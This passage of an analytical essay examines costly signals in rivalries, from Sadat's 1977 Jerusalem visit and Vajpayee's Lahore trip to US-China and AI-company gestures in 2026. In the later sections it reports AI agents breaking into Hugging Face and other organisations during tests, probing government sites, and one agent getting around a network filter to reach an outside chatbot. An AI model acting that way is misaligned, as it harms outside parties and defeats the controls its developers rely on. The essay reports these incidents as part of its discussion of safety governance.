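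The two states also still trade. In December 2025 Israel approved a $35 billion deal to sell Egypt natural gas until 2040. Israeli gas already meets about a sixth of Egypt's demand, according to JNS's *Israel's cold peace with Egypt and Jordan faces new regional strains*. The same article reports that intelligence contacts remain active. It also reports strong public hostility in Egypt, and says Israel's embassy there works mainly from Jerusalem because of threats. Most Egyptians and Israelis have never had the friendly relations many Israelis hoped for in November 1977.

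Israel held an election in October 2026, and in late November Gadi Eisenkot, a former chief of staff, had the mandate to form a government, according to World Israel News' *Netanyahu sets 10 demands for unity government* (2026). On 2 December the Israeli broadcaster Kan reported Egypt's demands of the next government, citing an unnamed Egyptian source. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Egypt urges Israel to drop 'Greater Israel' talk, Gaza emigration push*, Egypt wants a public commitment to peace between the two countries and an end to talk of a "Greater Israel" and of moving Gazans to Sinai. It also wants Israel to carry out its part of President Trump's plan for Gaza and to stop settler violence in the West Bank. None of the reported demands would change the treaty or its limits on forces in Sinai.

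## When one bold act works and when it fails

Sadat's visit led to negotiations that ended in a treaty, but one success doesn't show how often such visits work. In February 1999 India's prime minister, Atal Behari Vajpayee, rode a bus into Pakistan to offer peace, and by May Indian and Pakistani soldiers were fighting in the mountains of Kashmir. Many scholars of how rivals reduce tension would have advised both Sadat and Vajpayee to start with a smaller gesture.

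### Small steps

The best-known plan for small steps came from Charles Osgood, a psychologist at the University of Illinois. He noticed that in an arms race, each side already responds to the other by building weapons of its own. In 1961 he told Tocsin, a peace group at Harvard, that this pattern offered grounds for hope (*Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'*, The Harvard Crimson, 1961). Rivals who respond to each other's threats in kind might also do so with restraint.

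In Osgood's method, graduated reciprocation in tension reduction (GRIT), one side announces a modest conciliatory step, takes it without waiting for a deal, and invites the other side to respond. The first side can take more risk in its next step if the rival reciprocates, and can stop with little lost if the rival takes advantage. The Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives Reduce Tensions 50 Years Ago and Today* explains that each step had to be small and reversible enough to leave American security intact.

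According to *Unilateral Initiatives*, a Cold War essay, supporters of such steps conceded that they were risky but thought a continuing arms build-up was more dangerous. They also believed that the two sides feared each other too much to negotiate disarmament, so one had to move first.

President Kennedy knew Osgood's book, which came out in 1962. In June 1963 he announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not, and by August the two superpowers had signed a treaty banning such tests. This is the method's most famous success. But the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments only eight months before Kennedy's speech, so they may have been ready for an agreement anyway. The method still has supporters, including a writer in The American Conservative who has proposed it to President Trump as a way out of his standoff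 with Iran.

Small steps limit the sender's possible losses, but the rival also learns less from them. In the earlier example, the visit raised an Israeli's belief that Egypt was peaceful from 0.20 to 0.71. If Egypt instead takes a small step that he thinks is only 1.2 times as likely from a peaceful state as from a deceiving one, his belief rises to 0.23. Egypt would need thirteen such steps to persuade him as much as the visit did, assuming each step is independent evidence. But a deceiver who took the first small step would probably take the second as well, so the later steps would be weaker evidence.

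Osgood's method also depends on the rival expecting a reward for good behaviour. *Trust, Cooperation, and the Tradeoffs of Reciprocity* presents a model in which a state that reliably returns cooperation gives even hostile rivals a reason to cooperate, so it gets more cooperation now but learns less about what they want. A less responsive state learns more but misses out on hostile rivals' cooperation in the meantime.

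Which of these matters more depends on what is at stake. Osgood wanted to prevent a nuclear war, and restraint from a hostile Soviet Union was valuable whatever the motive. Israel in 1977 was deciding whether to hand over Sinai, which it could get back only by fighting, so it needed to know what Egypt wanted.

Egypt and Israel had also tried limited steps, in the Sinai agreements of 1974 and 1975, without ending Israelis' distrust. These were negotiated bargains, not the one-sided gestures Osgood had in mind, so they do not fairly test his method. But they support an argument that Shlomo Ben-Ami, a former Israeli foreign minister, made in the Taipei Times on the visit's thirtieth anniversary. He wrote that when two peoples have tried almost every diplomatic formula, the shock of an imaginative step can open new paths.

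### Why leaders take the gamble

The usual objections to large gestures are that a rival may take them for weakness and press harder, and that audiences at home may punish the leader who makes them. Shahin Berenji's *Accepting Risks and Making Bold Gestures* tries to explain why some leaders make such gestures anyway when they have safer ways to approach the rival.

His explanation of Sadat's choice draws on prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. They argued that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and tend to be cautious about gains but take risks to avoid losses. Offered a choice between losing $3,000 for certain and an 80 per cent chance of losing $4,000, most people take the gamble, even though its average loss is $3,200. When the same sums are winnings, most people take the certain $3,000.

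By 1977 Israel had held Sinai for ten years, and another Egyptian president might have come to treat that as normal. In *Sadat and the Road to Jerusalem*, Berenji argues that Sadat never accepted the loss. His reference point was still an Egypt that included Sinai, and neither war nor American mediation had got it back. Waiting for the Geneva conference would prolong the loss. Flying to Jerusalem might make his position worse, but it gave him a chance to recover everything.

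Being in a state of loss explains why Sadat would take a risk, but not why he chose a peaceful one. He had lost just as much by October 1973, when he gambled on war. Berenji argues that by 1977 Sadat also had empathy for the Israelis, meaning he understood their fears. He wanted to deal with Israel directly but expected talks to fail while Israelis were so suspicious, so he chose a gesture that addressed their fears.

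Prospect theory is needed to explain the trip only if Sadat himself thought it was a bad bet. If he was as confident as Stein believes that Begin would respond generously, a cautious man might have gone too.

Berenji also compared Sadat with Vajpayee and with Mikhail Gorbachev, who made bold offers to the United States as Soviet leader in the mid-1980s. He chose the three rivalries because they were very different, then looked for what the leaders had in common. All three acted when the other side had a strong, hawkish government, the rivalry had become expensive to sustain, and negotiations were deadlocked. They also shaped the initiatives personally, because they had lost faith in their own diplomats or in outside mediators.

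Sadat fits all of this well. Begin was newly in power, Egypt was short of money, the Geneva talks were stuck, and Sadat's own foreign minister opposed the trip. But these conditions explain when leaders make bold gestures, not whether the gestures succeed. Berenji chose cases in which the leader made one, so we can't tell how many other leaders faced the same pressures and made no such gesture. Losses and deadlock might also drive a leader into a gesture that his rival has no intention of answering.

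### The bus to Lahore

India and Pakistan had fought three wars since 1947, and both had tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. On 20 February 1999 India's prime minister, Atal Bihari Vajpayee, travelled to Pakistan on the first bus of a new service between Delhi and Lahore to meet his Pakistani counterpart, Nawaz Sharif. The idea had surprised both foreign ministries, according to ThePrint. Militants killed 26 Hindus in Jammu, in the Indian part of disputed Kashmir, and the Islamist party Jamaat-e-Islami held street protests in Pakistan, but Vajpayee was unmoved, according to Live History India's *A B Vajpayee*.

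In Lahore, Vajpayee went to the Minar-e-Pakistan, a tower that symbolises the creation of Pakistan, and declared that a stable and prosperous Pakistan was in India's interest. He led the Bharatiya Janata Party, a Hindu nationalist party, and many Hindu nationalists had never accepted the partition of 1947. Like Sadat's wreath for Israel's fallen soldiers, Vajpayee's visit to the tower was therefore a gesture that his own side had reason to resent.

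While Vajpayee dined with Sharif, Pakistan's army chief, General Pervez Musharraf, was planning to infiltrate the mountains around Kargil, according to The Fletcher Forum's *The Vajpayee Doctrine* (2018). The area is on the Indian side of the line that divides Kashmir, and Indian troops usually left many of their posts there empty in winter. They discovered the intruders in May, and hundreds of men on each side died before the fighting ended in July.

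Sharif was the elected head of government, but he did not control the army, and Musharraf overthrew him in October 1999. Musharraf later claimed that Sharif had known about the operation, which Sharif denied. Sharif was either deceiving his guest or sincere but unable to speak for the people who decided whether Pakistan would fight.

The visit could also have reassured Musharraf without making any difference. Reassurance helps when a rival is hostile because he is afraid. Musharraf may have feared India, but he also wanted to change the situation in Kashmir. If Vajpayee had convinced him that India was sincere about peace, he would still have wanted to change it, and he might have concluded that India was less likely to respond with a major war. Gur had worried in November 1977 that Sadat's visit was cover for an attack on Israel, but during Vajpayee's visit to Lahore, the host country's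 army was preparing to attack India.

Vajpayee also sacrificed less by making his journey than Sadat had. India had recognised Pakistan since 1947, so Vajpayee had no recognition to grant, and he gave up neither an ally nor India's claim to Kashmir. At home, his Pakistan policy had little support from the main political camps or the foreign policy establishment, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2018). But according to ThePrint, the public supported him each time he tried to make peace, and the opposition politician Jairam Ramesh considered peace with Pakistan one of the government's strongest assets in the 2004 election. A Pakistani officer could reasonably have thought that an Indian leader who did not want peace might have made the same popular trip.

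A bigger gesture might not have worked either. If Vajpayee had offered a concession in Kashmir, Musharraf could have accepted it and still gone ahead at Kargil. A smaller gesture would have been no safer, because Musharraf was already planning the operation when the bus arrived. Kargil is therefore weak evidence for preferring Osgood's method to bold acts, and better evidence that a gesture of any size can fail when the leader who receives it cannot restrain his own soldiers.

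Vajpayee also had no outside mediator like Carter. According to Ben-Ami, when General Gamasy questioned Sadat's flexibility in the 1974 talks with Israel, Sadat replied that "we are talking here about peace with the Americans!" American aid later gave Egypt and Israel a reason to keep their treaty. India has long rejected outside mediation over Kashmir, so nobody was ready to turn the visit to Lahore into an agreement that both armies would have a reason to keep.

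Vajpayee kept trying after Kargil. He invited Musharraf to talks at Agra in 2001 and went to Islamabad in 2004 despite an attack on the Indian parliament in between, as South Asian Voices' *Resetting India's Foreign Policy* recounts. The Carnegie Endowment credits him with having a possible route to a settlement in Kashmir by the time he left office, though India has not yet reached one. The two leaders had both successes and failures. Michael Krepon wrote of them in *India-Pakistan* that risk-taking leaders of nuclear rivals "can make big messes or big successes".

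By 2004 Musharraf both ruled Pakistan and commanded its army, so Vajpayee was dealing with someone who could keep a promise not to fight. That may be why he got further with Musharraf, who had planned the Kargil operation, than with Sharif. But the two countries had come close to full war in 2002, and the United States was pressing Pakistan to act against militants, so Musharraf had other reasons to negotiate.

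### Hawks, doves and the leader who has to answer

Unlike Sharif, who could not get his army to support peace, Begin could get the Knesset to approve it. Many scholars think he could do so because he was a hawk, a leader known for preferring confrontation to compromise. A familiar version of this argument is that only an anti-communist like Richard Nixon could have gone to China. Voters know less about a foreign rival than their leaders do, so when a leader proposes peace, they have to judge whether the rival has changed or the leader would have proposed peace anyway.

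Suppose an Israeli voter thinks there is an even chance that the moment is right for giving up land. He expects a dovish prime minister to propose it with probability 0.90 if the moment is right and 0.60 if it is not. For a hawk, he puts those probabilities at 0.40 and 0.05. If the dove proposes a withdrawal, the voter's belief that the moment is right rises from 0.50 to 0.60. If the hawk does, it rises to about 0.89. The numbers are invented, but the logic of costly signals also applies to a domestic audience, because the voter learns most from a leader who would normally have refused.

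Kenneth Schultz, who asked in 2005 whether hawks or doves deliver peace, traced this reasoning to earlier work on the value of biased advice. According to Goldfien (2025), in *To Agree or Not to Agree*, Schultz also pointed out that a hawk who negotiates moves towards the political centre, where he may win votes. A dove who negotiates confirms what his critics have always said about him.

Hawks have the opposite weakness, because they seldom want to negotiate. In the example, the hawk lets six out of ten good opportunities pass, while the dove misses only one. Goldfien therefore describes a trade-off between hawks' greater credibility at home and doves' greater motivation to seek peace. He argues that the balance depends on whether voters can remove the leader. In a democracy a leader needs credibility with voters, so hawks have the advantage. In an autocracy voters matter much less, so a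 dove can act on his desire for peace.

By this argument, Begin and Sadat made a good pair. Begin's first peace plan would have returned most of Sinai. According to a history of the negotiations that Goldfien cites, the Israeli public thought that if even Begin accepted such concessions, there could be no other choice. Just before the Knesset voted on the Camp David Accords, 75 per cent of Israelis supported them. If a Labour prime minister had negotiated the same agreement, Begin would probably have led the campaign against it.

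Sadat seems to have understood this. In 1975 he complained to the American ambassador that Israel had no leader who could guide its public. Berenji found that leaders tend to make bold gestures towards hawkish governments, which makes sense if a hawk is more likely to carry a deal through his own parliament. But winning over voters and parliament is not enough when the army can start a war without them, as the case of Sharif's elected government shows.

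Sadat could ignore the resignation of his foreign ministers, and his security men forcibly broke up student protests against the trip. That freedom made it easier for him to go but made the visit less convincing, since he had little to fear from public opinion at home if he later broke his promise.

Goldfien studies only two cases, the Egyptian-Israeli peace and the end of the Cold War, and both were successes, so his evidence can show how such a pairing might help but not how often it does. He recognises this and suggests that others study the full range of rivalries. His classification of Sadat as a dove is also open to question. It rests on Sadat's early views, including what he told American diplomats around the time he became president. Israelis in 1977 had not been part of those conversations and knew him mainly as the man who had attacked them on Yom Kippur.

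### How people respond to a rival's gesture

It matters whether Israelis saw Sadat as a hawk or a dove, because a reputation that helps a leader at home may hurt him abroad. Survey experiments by the political scientists Michaela Mattes and Jessica Weeks, which Goldfien cites, support the idea that hawks get more public backing at home for making peace. Mattes and Weeks later ran experiments on how Americans would react to a peace gesture from a foreign leader.

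Participants in two studies read about a Russian leader who made a conciliatory gesture in the Arctic. The researchers varied whether he was a hawk or a dove and how costly his gesture was. The United States was the stronger power in the region in one study, and Russia was in the other. Participants thought a hawk was less sincere than a dove who made the same gesture, and a costlier gesture did not reduce this difference.

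When the United States was stronger, participants gave more support to an American gesture in return if the Russian leader was a dove rather than a hawk, whether or not his own gesture was a costly signal. When Russia was stronger, a dove had this advantage only if his gesture was large enough to reverse the balance of power in the Arctic. If Russia was still stronger after the gesture, participants strongly opposed reciprocating with either kind of leader.

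Israel in November 1977 was more like the first of these cases. It had the stronger army and held Sinai, so it could respond to Sadat more safely. Pakistan in 1999 was more like the second, since India was much stronger and Vajpayee's visit did not change that. Mattes and Weeks surveyed Americans about their willingness to reciprocate, so their results may not apply to Pakistani generals deciding whether to attack. But the results suggest that Vajpayee would have struggled to win a concession from Pakistan even if Musharraf had stayed out of Kargil.

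In *Price of Peace*, Joshua Kertzer, Brian Rathbun and Nina Srinivasan Rathbun studied differences among the people who receive a signal. They ran two survey experiments on members of the American public about the 2015 agreement that limited Iran's nuclear programme. As mentioned earlier, costly signals in these experiments drove people's opinions further apart.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose one American thinks the probability that Iran is peaceful is 0.60, and another thinks it is 0.20. If both think Iran's concessions are four times as likely from a peaceful government as from one that isn't, their estimates rise to about 0.86 and 0.50, and the gap between them narrows slightly. But if the sceptic thinks the concessions are only 1.1 times as likely, because he expects Iran to cheat, his estimate rises only to about 0.22, and the gap grows from 0.40 to 0.64.

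Israelis reacted differently to Sadat's visit, and many who had been sceptical came to believe that Egypt wanted peace. One possible reason is that the visit was far more dramatic than Iran's acceptance of limits on centrifuges, and Israelis watched it happen. Another may be what each public heard from its own hawks. Many leading American hawks campaigned against the Iran agreement in 2015. Begin, a hawk himself, invited Sadat, stood beside him and told reporters that he was sincere, so Israelis who distrusted every Arab leader could still trust Begin. Nobody has tested this explanation on the Israelis of 1977, but it would connect the experiments on hawks with those on sceptics.

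### Conditions for success

A few cases and some experiments on Americans can't establish that any condition is strictly necessary. They do suggest that one bold act is more likely to work under these conditions:

1. **Mistrust is a main obstacle to agreement.** Sadat's sincerity mattered for Sinai, which Israel would trade for a real peace, but much less for the West Bank. In Kashmir, Musharraf had aims that no reassurance could satisfy.
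2. **A deceiver would find the act too expensive.** Sadat gave up his policy of non-recognition and broke with allies he would have needed in another war. Vajpayee kept all of India's claims and alliances.
3. **The leader who receives the gesture controls his armed forces.** Begin did, and Sharif did not.
4. **That leader can persuade his own sceptics.** Begin won 75 per cent support for the Camp David Accords. The experiments on the Iran agreement suggest that sceptics often discount a rival's gesture when they judge it for themselves.
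5. **The receiver can answer without putting itself in danger.** Mattes and Weeks's participants refused to reciprocate when Russia stayed stronger. Israel withdrew from Sinai in phases and only after Egypt had agreed to limits on its forces there.
6. **Someone turns the goodwill into an agreement before it fades.** Israelis' optimism had gone by February 1978, and it took Carter's mediation to rescue the talks. Vajpayee had no mediator, and the fighting at Kargil began within three months.

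## What the United States, China and the AI companies signalled in 2026

Egypt and Israel were arguing over territory that one could hand back to the other, whereas the rivals in AI are competing for a lead, and each fears what another might do with it. The United States leads in frontier AI (the most capable models at any given time) and tries to stay ahead by restricting the chips that Chinese companies can buy. Around the time of President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, his science adviser accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI from American companies, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). The American companies OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI also compete with one another, and any of them could lose customers by holding a model back for safety. Yet all these rivals face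 some of the same dangers. Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) mentions infrastructure hacking, help for people building bioweapons, and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks online) getting out of control.

A deceptive government or company in this rivalry talks about restraint in the hope that others will slow down while it carries on. A peaceful one would accept limits if its rivals did too. To tell them apart, an observer has to ask who bore the losses from an act, whether the rival could see it, whether the sender could quietly undo it later, and whether the rival responded.

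### The summits in Beijing and Washington

Trump and President Xi Jinping of China met three times in 2026. In May they agreed in Beijing to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). In the Chinese foreign ministry's account, *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), Xi asked whether the two countries could overcome the Thucydides Trap, the supposed tendency of a rising power and an established one to go to war. A few days later the ministry announced that the two governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

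Trump gave up little by making this trip. American presidents have visited China since Richard Nixon went in 1972, so his visit neither granted recognition nor broke a taboo. His government also kept pressuring China. Axios lists sanctions on three Chinese satellite-imagery firms and on refineries that bought Iranian oil. It also lists charges against a California mayor for acting as a Chinese agent, which prosecutors unsealed 48 hours before Trump landed.

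Both governments had also made concessions in the months before the summit. The United States eased its export controls on some AI chips, including Nvidia's H200, and China suspended its controls on rare earths and critical minerals until November 2026, according to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*. Selling chips could in principle be a costly signal, because the United States would lose more by it if it were determined to hold China back than if it were content to compete. But the H200 is only a second-tier Nvidia chip, and in November the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said China had ordered few of them because it was trying to build its own. Because its suspension was temporary, China could still threaten to cut off supplies.

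Xi came to Washington in September. Two days before the leaders met, Trump told the United Nations that he rejected a "globalist scheme" to rein in AI (Revell, 2026, *Trump rebrands AI, rejects 'globalist scheme' to control tech*). Xi told Trump that they could continue the AI dialogue and jointly prevent misuse of the technology, according to the Chinese account quoted in *'Always under human control'* (Stan, 2026). Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

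The main results were a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named after Trump's preferred term for AI, and a channel for the two governments to alert each other to serious AI incidents. It was unclear which incidents would call for using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Both governments confirmed the channel, and analysts thought such working groups could help stop disputes from escalating (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). In mid-November the channel was still not operating, and senior officials were contacting one another directly, according to people familiar with the talks quoted in Head Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to China as Trump Meets Xi*.

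An incident channel is worth building whatever the two sides want, since even a hostile government would prefer not to stumble into a war over a malfunctioning program. For the same reason, agreeing to one reveals very little about a government's intentions. Each side would also still have to decide whether to believe what the other said over the channel. If an AI agent from one country broke into the other's power grid, an official could call to explain that it was an accident, but a government that had ordered the attack would give the same explanation.

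Both sides continued to treat each other's technology as a threat after the talks. In October the United States ordered federal civilian agencies to stop using AI products from Chinese companies, and China's commerce ministry objected, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026).

### Xi at the airport

Trump flew to Shenzhen on 18 November for a meeting of Asian and Pacific leaders, and Xi met him at the airport. Xi had not done this for any foreign leader since he took power in 2012, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). They hugged briefly at the foot of the aircraft stairs while a band played both anthems. Xi was returning a courtesy, because Trump had met Xi's aircraft in September.

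The scene resembles Sadat's arrival at Ben Gurion airport, but Xi was the host, like the Israelis, who gave up almost nothing by firing their salute. Xi gave up some prestige by doing for Trump what he had refused to do for everyone else. Washington had also given him a reason to be colder by announcing new chip restrictions two days earlier, so the welcome is some evidence that he wanted relations to stay calm. But a Chinese leader who planned to overtake the United States while it relaxed would want calm too. Xi could still speed up China's AI programme without breaking any commitment he had made through the welcome.

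At their meeting the next day, Trump told Xi that "as long as you and I are in charge" the two countries would never have a problem. Taken literally, the assurance lasts only until one of them leaves office. The 1979 treaty's limits on forces in Sinai bound Sadat's successors too, but the Shenzhen meeting produced no comparable limit on AI.

### The chip rule

Chinese companies that could not buy Nvidia's best chips had been renting time on them in other countries' data centres. On 16 November the US Commerce Department issued a rule to stop this. It took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

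The rule requires an American licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives Chinese-owned companies more than a set amount of computing power. The limit is equivalent to about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil also need licences, unless the buyer is based in the United States. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence, according to NDTV Profit's *China Threatens Countermeasures After US Shuts Its 'Rent-A-Chip' Loophole*.

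China's commerce ministry said the next day that the rule departed from the consensus between the two leaders, and it threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times published the statement in *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Xi still met Trump's aircraft the following day. According to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, neither Trump's opening remarks to Xi nor China's account of their meeting mentioned chips.

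Nvidia, the overseas data centres and their Chinese customers bear most of the cost. Nvidia had lobbied against the rule, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026). A government that accepts losses for one of its most valuable companies shows that it cares about the result. In that sense the rule is a better signal than anything at the summits, but it signals to Beijing that Washington wants to slow China down.

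Domestic politics makes the signal harder to interpret. Reuters reported in *US to curb China's access to AI chips*, published in The Straits Times, that the Commerce Department was rushing to appear tough after press reports that it had ignored smuggling. Reuters also noted that Trump often threatens or imposes technology restrictions before meetings with Beijing, so the rule may have been partly a bargaining move.

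Suppose, with invented numbers, that a Chinese official sees a 0.40 probability that the United States wants stable competition and a 0.60 probability that it wants to cripple China's AI industry. He expects the United States to issue such a rule with probability 0.90 if it wants to cripple the industry, and 0.20 if it wants stability. After the rule, his belief that it wants stability falls to about 0.13. If he decides that the smuggling reports would have pushed even a government that wanted stability to act, and raises 0.20 to 0.60, his belief falls only to about 0.31. Chinese officials may not make this allowance if they react to a rival's hostile acts as the Americans in Kim's experiment did.

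They would also have noticed that the Commerce Department's announcement described the rule as written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes that phrase as a sign of a split inside the administration. Treasury Secretary Bessent had also negotiated the incident channel with China, and he sees no contradiction between the channel and the rule. In The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a Reuters report from 10 November, he said that the two countries must work together to avoid misunderstandings while they compete for supremacy. His policy could reassure China that the United States does not want an accidental war, but not about how the United States would use a lead in AI.

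The United States could still withdraw or soften the rule. It is an interim measure, open for comments until 19 January 2027, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, and their trade truce ends on 10 January. Trump has suggested that China might buy Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the best, but he would be giving up much less by then.

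### Trump's speech and the promise about military decisions

On 19 November Trump told the APEC summit in Shenzhen that AI was "almost completely good", though some bad elements needed careful handling. He then said the United States opposed any "globalist regulation" of AI and would not let anyone stifle it, as News' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026) reports. He told NBC that he and Xi had agreed that guardrails were good, at least on a minimal basis. When asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not gone into definitions, according to a Reuters story in HuffPost Greece's *Τραμπ*.

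Trump had rejected international control at the UN and again in front of Xi, so accepting it later would embarrass him. He was tying his hands against the kind of agreement that might reassure China. If he later accepted limits, his record might help him persuade Americans, as Begin's helped him persuade Israelis.

On 20 November Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). China's public version is more general and could cover civilian as well as military AI. Xinhua quoted Xi as telling Trump that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Bessent himself first spoke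 of "any military decisions" and then of "major" military operations, which would leave smaller ones uncovered.

Even a precise version of this promise would be close to cheap talk. Neither government can look inside the other's command systems, and either could remove the human from the decision by changing software, without moving any forces. Making the promise also requires no sacrifice in peacetime. It may still help, for instance by giving cautious officers on both sides an argument against automating too much.

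### Anthropic's evaluators

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made the most direct attempt to slow the companies' race. His 12 September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion* (2026) reports that Altman, who runs OpenAI, agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and pledged to match the commitment, and that Musk posted "Dario is right".

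This exchange looks more like graduated reciprocation than like Sadat's visit. One company publicly committed on its own to a limited step, and a rival promised to do the same. But Anthropic moved first only on the step that did not require it to slow down. It left slowing down, the larger sacrifice, to an agreement among all the companies. The separating condition implies that even a sincere company would not slow down alone if it expected no rival to follow.

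Embedding outside evaluators in AI companies could become a costly signal, because a company that planned to ignore its safety promises would have much more to fear from them than a company that planned to keep its promises. As of September, however, Anthropic and OpenAI had only promised to admit such evaluators, and the value of that promise depends on what the evaluators may see and whether they may publish it.

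Rivals also had a recent reason to doubt how long such commitments last. In February Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The change is understandable if Anthropic thought it would be stopping alone, but it also shows that a company can undo a published commitment by revising its policy.

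### OpenAI's pauses and the shelved model

OpenAI went beyond a promise and gave up training time. In July its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused one kind of training of its latest models for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its own *Path to Astra* (2026).

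On 20 September an agent in another training run got around a network filter and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training and testing of its most capable models, and their use with tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed American government sites. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident in its additional safeguards. On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model had not reliably stayed within OpenAI's limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026).

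These were real losses, because a company cannot recover weeks of lost training in a race measured in months, and a competitor may win the customers who would have bought the shelved model. OpenAI still had a new product, GPT-6 Astra, which it had begun releasing at the start of September.

But OpenAI acted because its agents were breaking into other people's computers, and it did not present the pauses as an offer to its rivals. Even a company interested only in winning might well have paused, because another break-in could have brought lawsuits, angry customers and tougher regulation. A senator had already opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack. Google and Anthropic could therefore learn little from the pauses about whether OpenAI would hold back for their sake.

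Rivals could see that a product was missing, but they had to take OpenAI's word for which training it had stopped and for how long. Anthropic also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks that summer, after its own models had breached three organisations during tests. Each company was responding to its own accidents, so the similar timing does not show that one was answering the other.

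OpenAI's rivals did not match its restraint. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after Amodei's essay, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, two days after the news about GPT-6.1 Astra. Neither company broke a promise, because neither had agreed to wait.

### How Meta and Beijing answered

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied on 15 September that the industry did not need a general slowdown. He pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). He argued that a company can hold back a dangerous model without an agreement. That may be true of dangers the company would be blamed for, but it is less convincing about the pace of AI development, where each company may be willing to slow down only if the others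 do.

Meta signed a voluntary White House accord on 29 September, along with Anthropic, Google, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The signatories accepted internal controls and outside auditors, but the accord has no legal force. Meta gave up little by signing, and staying out would have set it apart from its main competitors in front of the president.

Beijing responded publicly by asking for cooperation on safety while continuing to develop AI. In Washington and Shenzhen, Xi called for human control of AI. Opening the November summit, he urged governments to deepen cooperation on AI and turn innovation into growth, according to The Standard's *China's Xi calls for greater international cooperation on AI*. China's commerce ministry says its policy gives equal weight to development and security. China did not offer to slow its own companies in any of these statements.

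China has reason to distrust an American call for a slower pace. If everyone slowed down now, the United States would keep its lead, and the new chip rule would keep making it harder for China to catch up. Amodei may have been sincere in his essay, but he could not make promises for Washington. Bessent said in November that American laboratories needed to keep their technological lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, and Chinese officials would have to plan for that policy even if they believed Amodei.

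### Whether any of these was a costly signal

| Act | Who paid | Could the rival see it? | Could the sender undo it? | How did the rival answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue and incident channel | Hardly anyone | Yes | Yes | Both governments agreed to it |
| American sales of H200 chips | The United States, a little of its lead | Yes | Yes, for future sales | China ordered few |
| Xi's airport welcome | Xi, some prestige | Yes | No, but it did not bind him | It returned Trump's welcome in September |
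| Promise on military decisions | Nobody yet | Only the words | Yes, in secret | Xi endorsed human control in general terms |
| Chip rule | Nvidia, data centres and Chinese companies | Yes | Yes | China threatened countermeasures |
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic and OpenAI, once the work starts | The promise, but not yet the results | Yes | OpenAI matched Anthropic |
| OpenAI's pauses and shelved model | OpenAI | In part | Yes, but not the lost time | Rivals kept releasing models |

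None of these acts was a costly signal of peaceful intent towards a rival. The two governments made friendly gestures that a deceiver could easily have made too. The chip rule was expensive, but it made China more suspicious. OpenAI's pauses were also expensive, and they are fairly good evidence that it will hold back a model it cannot control. They do not show whether it would hold back a controllable model that would put it ahead.

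## Whether AI offers a comparable gesture

Governments and companies sent no costly signal of peaceful intent in 2026, though they may have had one available. Whether a leader in an AI rivalry can make a gesture like Sadat's journey depends on what he could give up that a rival would see, value and believe.

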